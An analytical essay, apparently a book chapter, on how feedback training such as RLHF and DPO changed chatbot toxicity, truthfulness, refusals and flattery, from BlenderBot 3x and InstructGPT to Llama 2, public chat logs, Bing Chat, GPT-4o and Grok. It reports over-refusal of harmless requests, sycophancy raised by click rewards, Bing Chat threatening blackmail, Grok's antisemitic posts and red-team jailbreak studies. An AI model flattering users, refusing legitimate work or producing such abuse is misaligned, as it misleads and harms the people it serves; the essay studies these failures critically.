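Meta trained BlenderBot 3x from the same base model as BlenderBot 3, OPT-175B, and on the same dialogue datasets. The main addition was feedback from the public demo. Users had reacted to fewer than one message in twenty, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to label the rest as good or bad.

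The data included 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users and 22,928 judgements from paid annotators. A reward model trained on the clicks gave the right label 80.7% of the time, and one trained on the annotators' judgements did so 88.8% of the time. The second model had an advantage because the correct labels in the test also came from annotators. Leaving out users whose clicks repeatedly contradicted the model's predictions raised the first model's accuracy only to 82.0%.

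Meta used the replies labelled good as ordinary examples for next-token training. For the bad ones, it used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (*The CRINGE Loss*, 2022) designed for cases where a developer knows that a reply is bad but has no better one to replace it.

Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. At each position in a bad reply, the method takes the score of the token that the reply used, s_bad. It then draws an alternative from the model's other top-scoring tokens and takes its score, s_alt. Training lowers this loss:

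log( 1 + e^(s_bad − s_alt) )

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the bad token scores 2 higher, the loss is 2.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the loss is 0.13. Training therefore pushes the bad token down until it ranks well below the alternatives. RLHF uses the same formula to train a reward model, but compares two replies instead of two tokens.

The method is crude because it penalises every token in a bad reply, including harmless words. The alternatives also come from the model itself, so they may be no better. Still, in tests by Adolphs and colleagues, it beat several older methods, including Director, at avoiding toxic replies and contradictions.

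Meta used the Cringe loss to train the chatbot on a fixed set of good and bad replies, had it write new replies to the same conversations, labelled those and trained it again. BlenderBot 3x went through three such rounds. This method is not RLHF, because the reward model does not score the chatbot's replies as it trains.

Annotators then judged replies from each version to a sample of 213 conversations from the demo.

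| | Good | Inappropriate | Off topic | Nonsensical | Ignored the last message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| After round 1 | 88.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| After round 2 | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| After round 3 | 94.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

Most of the improvement came from replies that made more sense and stayed on topic. Inappropriate replies also became rarer, but they were so uncommon that the drop may reflect only a handful of cases. If annotators judged 500 replies from each version, for example, the number of inappropriate ones would have fallen from six or seven to two.

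A newer base model did not produce the same gain. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, a later Meta model, on BlenderBot 3's original datasets, and annotators called only 75.8% of the larger version's replies good. Its rate of inappropriate replies was 0.9%, slightly lower than BlenderBot 3's. The Llama versions were much smaller than OPT-175B and had less dialogue in their original training text, so this is only weak evidence about newer base models.

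Meta also put both bots on the public site, where users flagged 0.15% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate and 0.07% of BlenderBot 3x's. The test had only 957 conversations. If they were split evenly and averaged 12 bot messages each, as in the earlier logs, users flagged about nine messages from BlenderBot 3 and four from BlenderBot 3x. If both bots were equally likely to be flagged, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Both bots also had an improved safety classifier, so the test measured only the effect of changing the underlying model.

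On the project page, Xu and colleagues write that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses in challenging situations. The annotators' test cannot support this because it included only conversations that were safe up to that point. Their evidence on hostile conversations comes from experiments with a smaller model.

### Approval did not make BlenderBot safer

Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They sorted conversations from the demo into four levels of hostility, then had each model continue them. They used a safety classifier to judge whether the replies were safe and the reward model to judge whether they were good in general. The table leaves out the two middle levels.

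| Training | Safe replies, least hostile conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations | Good replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| General approval feedback | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Approval feedback, plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Approval feedback, plus one fixed safe reply | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
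| Approval feedback, plus varied safe replies | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Approval feedback, plus varied safe replies and examples of when not to use them | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

General approval feedback made the model's replies better without making them safer. In the most hostile conversations, the trained model's safety score was 4.4 points lower than the original model's, though the difference could be due to chance. The safety percentages all match whole numbers of replies out of 500, so the difference would be 22 replies. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores depended on many things besides safety, and that it labelled some unsafe replies as good.

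Telling the model which replies were unsafe did not help much either. The model often became incoherent, apparently because it had learned what to avoid but not what to write about a sensitive subject. It did far better when Meta paired unsafe conversations with an example of a safe reply, which called the subject sensitive and suggested talking about something else.

When the safe reply was a single fixed message, the model used it far too often, even in harmless conversations. Meta reduced this by writing several versions that mentioned the topic being discussed. It then added harmless conversations to the training data, with the safe reply as the bad example. The classifier labeled almost all of the final model's replies safe, and the model's general quality was as high as with approval feedback alone.

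The 99% figures may overstate the improvement, because the classifier that scored the replies had also picked out the unsafe messages for the training data. The model could have learned to avoid what the classifier recognised while still making other offensive remarks. However, much of the improvement was probably real, because the training taught the model to change the subject politely, which is harmless. BlenderBot 3's external filter already changed the subject, but after the training the model could do it by itself.

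We cannot tell from these results how safe the full-size BlenderBot 3x was with hostile users. Xu and colleagues used the safety classifier to label its training data, but they do not mention the examples of safe replies when they describe that training.

Meta also used the annotators' judgements to retrain the classifier. On messages from the demo, its F1 score rose from 51.4 to 98.4. F1 combines the share of unsafe messages that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The old classifier's score is unfairly low because it had been running during the demo, so any offensive bot messages left in the logs were ones it had missed. The retrained classifier did worse on an older set of hostile messages, scoring 78.7 instead of 86.2. Still, people's feedback clearly improved the filter on the kind of messages it would face, without any change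 to the chatbot's training.

### What RLHF did to GPT-3

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF more clearly. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with two further-trained copies, one given only supervised fine-tuning and the other given supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. All three models had 175 billion parameters and the same original training.

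Contractors preferred the RLHF version's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when each request to GPT-3 began with text carefully chosen to help it follow instructions. Contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. People liked the result of the training, but that did not make the model less abusive.

To test this, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue 5,000 openings of varying toxicity. An automatic detector scored each continuation from 0 (least toxic) to 1 (most toxic). The table gives the average scores and the results from TruthfulQA.

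| | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no special request | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, when asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, when asked to be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| TruthfulQA answers that were true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA answers that were true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

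Without a special request, InstructGPT, the RLHF version, was as toxic as GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it was 16% less toxic on average, but supervised fine-tuning had already achieved nearly all of that. When asked to be biased, it was 40% more toxic than GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at doing what people asked, including when they asked for abuse. This fits OpenAI's instruction to its contractors to put helpfulness first.

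RLHF did much more for truthfulness. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of true answers, but mostly because the model gave answers that contained little information. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only two points. RLHF then raised it by more than 40 points.

The size of that gain depends on how the test is run. Those scores come from automatic graders. Human graders found an improvement that Ouyang and colleagues describe as small but significant. With a different prompt, which included examples and told the models to answer carefully, the share of true and informative answers rose only from 24.2% for GPT-3 to 31.5% after RLHF.

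InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a document. It added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is an easier problem than Galactica's invented citations, because the user's message contains all the correct information.

The training did not reduce bias on CrowS-Pairs, the sentence pairs that Taylor's team also used for Galactica. Ouyang and colleagues used a different measure from Taylor's team, calculating how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences in a pair. A score of 1 means an even split. GPT-3 scored 0.410 and the RLHF version 0.413. When the models were instructed to be respectful, they scored 0.362 and 0.243, so the RLHF version divided its probability less evenly. The score does not show which sentence a model rated as more probable, and Ouyang and colleagues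 saw no clear pattern. The model seemed to become more certain whether or not its choice was the stereotyped one.

### Training for harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply.

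Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted as training goals. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two replies, and one trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at judging helpfulness. People could provoke a chatbot trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone far more easily than one trained on both kinds of judgement. This helps explain why InstructGPT became more toxic when asked to be biased.

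Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested the combined training with 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies. Each was randomly assigned one of four kinds of model without knowing which:

- a base model with one example conversation in its input, so that it would act as a chatbot
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
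- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a reward model picked the two least harmful to show the crowdworker
- a model with RLHF

The 14 good examples made no clear difference. Both methods that used a reward model helped. At the largest size, 52 billion parameters, RLHF and picking the best of 16 replies got equal harmlessness scores from the reward model. Much of the benefit therefore came from the model of people's judgements, and reinforcement learning was only one way to use it. Picking the best reply leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged but requires it to write many replies each time, whereas RLHF does most of its extra computation during training.

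RLHF worked better in larger models by this measure, but the measure favoured RLHF because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well on the same reward model. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size in crowdworkers' ratings of their own success. The researchers also found that picking from 16 replies was the most effective protection, though mainly because models using this method tended to be evasive.

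Crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of attempts overall. Nearly half of all attempts were against the largest model with the 14 examples and no feedback training, so this figure is not a failure rate for RLHF. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers looked at a sample of conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original crowdworker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure. RLHF made failures less common, but the RLHF models still gave some very harmful replies.

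Feedback training had less effect on bias. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made the model write more positively about every racial and religious group they tested, but they could not easily tell whether the differences between groups had shrunk. The RLHF model's gender bias closely followed that of the base model.

They also found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning but generally raised large models' scores, and they warned against drawing conclusions from small models alone. This is another reason the results from the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot may not apply to a model 58 times as large.

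### Llama 2 before and after chat training

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as both a base model and a chatbot, so the whole effect of the later training is easy to see. *Llama 2* (2023) reports how often the models produced toxic text on ToxiGen, a test about minority groups, and how often their TruthfulQA answers were both true and informative.

| Parameters | Toxic text, base model | Toxic text, chatbot | True and informative, base model | True and informative, chatbot |
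|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% | 50.18% | 64.14% |

Chat training almost eliminated toxicity on this test, while making the base model ten times as large did not reduce it. Larger models were more truthful, but chat training improved truthfulness more, and the smallest chatbot scored higher than the largest base model. These TruthfulQA scores are not comparable with Galactica's 26%, which came from a multiple-choice version. Even the best chatbot in the table gave an untrue or uninformative answer about a third of the time.

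By contrast, OpenAI's training of InstructGPT barely changed toxicity when users made no special request. Both the tests and the training differed between the two companies. Meta had people write safe replies to provocative prompts, trained a separate reward model for safety and used provocative prompts during RLHF.

Meta used several methods together, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. The supervised stage seems to have worked quickly. After only a few thousand examples of safe replies, the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, and Meta switched entirely to RLHF. An early version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote a scam email on request, while a later version with RLHF refused, but this is only one example.

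In another experiment, Meta varied the amount of safety data used in RLHF, adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a fixed set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst replies gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. These scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they may overstate the improvement.

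*Llama 2* suggests that comparisons helped with the worst replies because people find it easier to recognise a bad reply than to write a perfect one. A reward model can therefore learn to give bad replies low scores, while supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate all its examples, including those by the least careful annotators. A few terrible replies are enough to cause a scandal, so removing them may matter more than improving the average reply.

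Testers also found it harder over time to provoke the chatbot into bad replies. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter version, or from about one every half hour to less than one every two hours. That is a large improvement, but a public chatbot has many more users than Meta had testers.

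### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work credits supervised fine-tuning more than the popular account does. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions in many languages. The base models almost never refused harmful requests and often wrote toxic text, while the tuned ones refused reliably. Developers often include some feedback training in the tuned models they release, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

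To train on preferences, the researchers in the same study needed pairs of responses to a prompt, one a refusal and the other a harmful answer, both written by the fine-tuned model. Most harmful prompts gave no such pair because the model never complied. The researchers had 91,642 supervised examples for ordinary harmful requests but could collect only 1,758 pairs, so feedback training had few mistakes left to correct.

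Feedback training can still teach a model when a refusal is unnecessary. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested the two stages separately in Hausa, a West African language. After supervised fine-tuning alone, one model refused 40.5% of harmless requests. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The refusal rate for harmless requests fell to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. Meta had solved a similar problem in BlenderBot by adding examples of when not to change the subject.

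Preference training may fail if the model has not already learned to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a small Portuguese model with DPO, and the model complied with harmful requests after each one. In one attempt, the model learned to rank the preferred reply above the rejected one in nearly every training pair, but its written replies did not change.

One possible reason is that feedback training changes the probabilities of replies a model can already produce. If a model refuses one time in a million and training makes refusal a thousand times as likely, it will still refuse in only one of every thousand replies. Supervised examples can make refusals common enough for feedback training to refine them.

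Bad examples can also be useful in themselves. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on pairs of better and worse replies using DPO, and the model's test scores rose. When the institute used only the better replies, for supervised fine-tuning, the scores fell on every task (*Olmo 3*, 2025). These tests measured ability, so they do not show that the same is true for safety. But in the small BlenderBot experiments, adding bad replies to the good ones raised the reward model's score only from 90.3% to 90.4%.

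Later training can undo safe behaviour. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that further supervised fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did not.

### Unnecessary refusals

A chatbot can avoid harmful replies by refusing to say anything useful. Early in Anthropic's project, many RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to any slightly sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

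Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the data. Refusing is easy to learn and gets a good harmlessness score, while being helpful takes more skill. Their crowdworkers had also chosen the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to answer a difficult question well. Using more helpfulness prompts in RLHF partly solved the problem.

Llama 2's chatbot wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It did much worse on 210 harmless requests that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Wrong refusals became more common on both sets as Meta added safety data. The chatbot sometimes refused harmless requests because they contained words such as "bomb", a milder version of Zo's problem with the word "Quran". These refusals mainly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive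 subjects, so an average over ordinary requests hides the problem.

InstructGPT also tended to avoid giving a clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that contractors had rewarded such answers because OpenAI had told them to value humility.

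### Confidence and calibration

Feedback training may also make a model's confidence less informative. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Training on preferences may weaken this match by making the model give more probability to the kind of answer people like, whether or not it has good reason to be more certain.

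Feedback training appears to narrow the range of a model's answers. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically makes a language model's outputs much less varied. RLHF made Llama 2 give nearly the same answer to a factual question each time, even with settings that normally make replies more varied. The model kept more of its variety in poems and other creative text.

Suppose a base model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A user who asks repeatedly can see from the varying answers that neither is certain. If training makes the model give the first answer every time, the user loses that warning, even if the answer is wrong.

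A narrower range does not prove worse calibration, because the model may also be right more often. To find out, researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy before and after the training. Bai and colleagues checked the calibration of their reward model, which became less reliable at high scores, but that check does not measure how well the chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Flattery

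People often like to hear that they are right, so training on their preferences could teach a chatbot to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy became stronger after RLHF, and analyses how training on preferences can amplify it.

The formula for RLHF's ideal solution, given earlier, shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose an honest reply and a flattering one start out equally likely, and raters prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly will score the flattering reply about 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, RLHF multiplies that reply's odds by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the chatbot will choose it over the honest one 88% of the time. A larger β would reduce the effect but also weaken everything useful that the chatbot learns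 from the feedback.

Experiments disagree on whether models are sycophantic before RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that found sycophancy in base models and another researcher who could not reproduce this with OpenAI's base models. The paper argues that the disagreement is partly due to the usual test, in which researchers ask a question, add a user's mistaken opinion and count how often the model changes its answer. That count depends on both how strongly the opinion influences the model and how sure the model was to begin with.

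For example, suppose a user's opinion cuts the odds of the right answer to a third of what they were. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 60% would then give it 33% and switch. A model that started at 90% would give it 75% and keep its answer. The opinion had the same influence on both, but only the first model would look sycophantic.

The researchers compared 13 base and trained versions of open models and found that training after the base stage changed the models' initial certainty far more than it changed the influence of the user's opinion. A model can therefore seem to flatter users more mainly because it has become less sure of its answers, or to flatter them less mainly because it has become surer. This does not rule out flattery caused by RLHF, especially in praise or advice where there is no right answer to change.

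## Public chatbots after ChatGPT, in logs and in withdrawals

Researchers choose the prompts in an experiment, but the public is less predictable, and some people will spend hours trying to make a chatbot misbehave. Since 2023, researchers have published large logs of the public's conversations with chatbots, and companies have explained why they withdrew or restricted several chatbots released after ChatGPT.

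### Two million conversations

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, if they agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. Users did not need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the site collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Roughly three-quarters were with GPT-3.5.

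The other large log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), comes from a site for comparing chatbots. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors could talk to one model or put the same question to two, sometimes without knowing which two. Almost half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that was the site's default.

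Both teams ran the messages through OpenAI's Moderation API, the safety classifier that ChatGPT launched with. Zhao and colleagues also used Detoxify, an open-source classifier. The table shows the share of WildChat messages that each classifier flagged.

| | Detoxify | Moderation | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot's messages | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

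On the comparison site, Moderation flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. About 62% of the flagged conversations contained sexual content, 39% harassment and 7% hate, and some fell into several categories.

### Why BlenderBot 3's rate is not comparable

Annotators judged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate, while Moderation flagged 5.18% of the chatbot messages in WildChat. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's models were nearly five times as bad as the chatbot that had embarrassed Meta a few months earlier.

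Much of the flagged text was probably what the user had asked for. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that Moderation flagged, and about 62% of a sample of opening prompts were requests for help with creative or other writing. The classifier flags an erotic story even if the user asked for it, but writing one on request is a different failure from insulting a minority in an ordinary chat. Whether the chatbot should have refused depends on its developer's policy. If sexual content made up the same share of the chatbot's flagged messages, Moderation flagged only about 0.6% of all the chatbot's messages for anything else. That is lower than BlenderBot 3's 1.1%, but it isn't good evidence of progress, because the classifier misses a lot.

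Both classifiers flagged only 38% of the chatbot messages that at least one of them flagged. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one had flagged and found that most were toxic. The overlap allows a rough estimate of the true rate, including messages that both missed. Detoxify flagged 3.91% of chatbot messages, and it caught 48% of those that Moderation flagged (2.50% of all chatbot messages out of 5.18%). If it also caught 48% of all toxic messages, the true rate was 3.91% divided by 0.48, or about 8%. The real figure could be higher, because both classifiers probably catch the same blatant messages, or lower, because some of the flagged messages are not toxic.

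Zheng and colleagues tested a newer version of Moderation on 110 difficult messages, most of them toxic ones that an earlier version had missed. It got an F1 score of 36 out of 100, and GPT-4 got 71 on the same task.

The choice of users and conversations affects the flagged rate more than the choice of classifier. Zhao and colleagues ran Moderation on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share, and it flagged 0.28% of the chatbot's messages. The rate in WildChat was 18 times as high, although both sets come from OpenAI's models. WildChat drew people who wanted a free chatbot that didn't ask for their name, while ShareGPT drew people who wanted to show off a clever answer. A few users can also raise the rate. One jailbreak, a prompt written to get a chatbot to break its rules, appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. It produced a flagged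 reply 62% of the time.

Two technical differences may also have raised WildChat's rate. BlenderBot 3's filter replaced some of its worst replies before annotators saw them, whereas Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's API, probably without the ChatGPT site's filter. WildChat's replies were also long, averaging 441 tokens, and a longer reply is more likely to contain a passage that a classifier will flag.

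### Comparing models within a log

The logs are better for comparing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a reanalysis of the English conversations collected by Zheng's team, notes that the same classifier scored every model. It also describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people tend to start with hostile or explicit prompts, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

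The first three columns of figures below come from the logged conversations. For the last column, Zheng and colleagues chose 50 conversations with jailbreak attempts and sent them to each model.

| | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply | Flagged replies to the same 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% | Not reported |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 74% |
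| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Llama 2 chatbot, 13B | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 16% |

Vicuna-33B seems about eight times as bad as Vicuna-13B, but users sent it flagged messages seven times as often. The two models belong to the same family, so most of the gap must come from what users sent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that some visitors used scripts to submit near-identical prompts in bulk.

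Sending every model the same 50 attacks removes that problem, and the differences between models remain large. The version of Vicuna tested was built on Llama 2, the same base model as Meta's chatbot, with supervised fine-tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations. It had no specific safety training, and Moderation flagged 33 of its 50 replies. Moderation flagged only 8 replies from Meta's chatbot, which was trained with both examples of safe replies and RLHF. This supports the before-and-after results for Llama 2, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the safe examples and how much from RLHF.

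Meta's chatbot also refused legitimate requests. When Zheng and colleagues asked its 7-billion-parameter version to label toxic messages, as a content moderator would, it refused almost every time and scored zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less cautious, and each gave a flagged reply to about a third of the attacks.

WildChat seems to show an improvement over time. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged the chatbot's messages more often than users' messages. After June the chatbot's rate fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. They may be right, but they also suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October to save money, so the mix of models, and probably of users, changed at almost the same time.

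More recent logs cover more chatbots but have similar problems. *ShareChat* (2025) analyses publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Messages in the ChatGPT conversations had an average toxicity score of about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. We can't conclude from this that ChatGPT improved on WildChat's 5.18%, because WildChat's figure is the share of messages that were flagged, and people chose which conversations to share in ShareChat.

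The newer data confirm that the choice of classifier matters. Detoxify gave higher toxicity rates than Moderation for users' messages on four of the five services, while Moderation gave higher rates for the chatbots' replies on four of the five. WildChat has the same pattern. *ShareChat* also found that toxic users tended to get toxic replies. Measured in two ways, the correlation for ChatGPT was 0.66 and 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of this correlation must come from chatbots writing what people asked for, and some may come from chatbots adopting users' tone.

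The companies that run these services have complete logs but, as Zheng and colleagues note, often keep them private for commercial reasons. The public logs also contain few long conversations. In WildChat, only 3.7% of conversations go beyond ten exchanges, so a fault that appears after the fifteenth would hardly affect the averages.

### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft's Bing Chat, which combined an early version of GPT-4 with web search, had a fault of that kind. Microsoft opened a preview on 7 February 2023, and within days the chatbot had declared its love for a New York Times reporter and threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor. Fortune (2023) also lists more ordinary mistakes, including wrong financial calculations and confusion about the current year.

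A week into the preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. Microsoft blamed the odd behaviour on chats of 15 or more questions. It said the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

On 17 February, after ten days without a limit, Microsoft kept Bing Chat available but limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. Bing cleared the conversation at the end of each session. Another Microsoft post, *The new Bing & Edge*, announced the limit and reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The limit was unpopular, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that Microsoft soon raised it to 6 exchanges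 per session and 60 per day.

Microsoft's explanation is plausible but incomplete. As with BlenderBot 3, one bad reply makes another more likely, and short sessions stop this from building up. But ChatGPT used similar technology and allowed longer chats, with much less trouble. Gary Marcus, writing in Communications of the ACM, was puzzled that two such similar systems behaved so differently.

Some outside observers thought Microsoft had skipped RLHF for Bing Chat. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, described fine-tuning, classifiers and thousands of simulated conversations in which the model played a hostile user, but did not mention RLHF. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more training. If the observers were right, Bing Chat is a rare case in which a company released a more capable model with less feedback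 training and the model behaved worse.

Microsoft has not published the training recipe, however, and Bing Chat also differed from ChatGPT in its system prompt and its ability to search the web. Its searches returned articles about its own outbursts, and a model given text that describes it as unhinged may well continue in that style.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some users therefore had the update for up to five days. ChatGPT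 had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The flattery appeared after OpenAI changed its training, without any involvement from trolls. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to those it already used in reinforcement learning. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

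This can happen even if every reward works as intended. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the click reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the click reward counts for a fifth as much as the main one, the honest reply wins by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If it counts for four-fifths as much, the flattering reply wins by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and training makes flattery more common. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

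Meta had already found that a reward model trained on BlenderBot 3 users' clicks was less accurate than one trained on paid annotators' judgements. OpenAI also used clicks to test the update, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' ratings.

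This is the clearest case since ChatGPT of feedback training itself spoiling a release. We still can't be sure how much of the damage came from the clicks, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, and restoring the old version undid all of these changes at once.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its other tests looked good.

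### Grok and Tay

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X, the platform Tay used when it was called Twitter. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. In one reply about the deadly floods in Texas, it recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate".

In the apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update made at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally restored old instructions affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, Grok then drew on existing posts even when they contained extremist views. xAI removed the code responsible, rewrote the system around it and published the new system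 prompt.

Tay and Grok are both said to have lasted 16 hours, but for Tay that is the whole time from launch to shutdown, while for Grok it is how long a faulty update was live, from 11 PM on Monday to about 3 PM on Tuesday, Pacific time. xAI paused Grok's public replies on Tuesday evening, which may have been when the update ended, at about 6 PM Eastern time, or a few hours later. xAI was still deleting Grok's posts when Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) appeared, just after 6 PM Pacific time.

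| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the 16 hours covers | Its entire first run | One update to a chatbot already in use |
| Where the abuse came from | Users dictated much of it; Tay produced some by itself | The model wrote it, sometimes after leading prompts |
| Company's explanation | A coordinated attack on a vulnerability | Old instructions restored by mistake |
| Check on outgoing posts | Filtering that missed obvious slurs | xAI announced a block on hate speech afterwards |
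| What the company withdrew | The whole chatbot, permanently | Public replies on X, temporarily; private chat stayed open |

Grok's failure was worse than Tay's in one respect, because users had dictated many of Tay's worst tweets, whereas Grok composed its own antisemitic arguments and applied them to the news. Grok's developer had a far more advanced model and nine years of warnings since Tay, but still let a chatbot post to the same platform without an adequate check on what it wrote.

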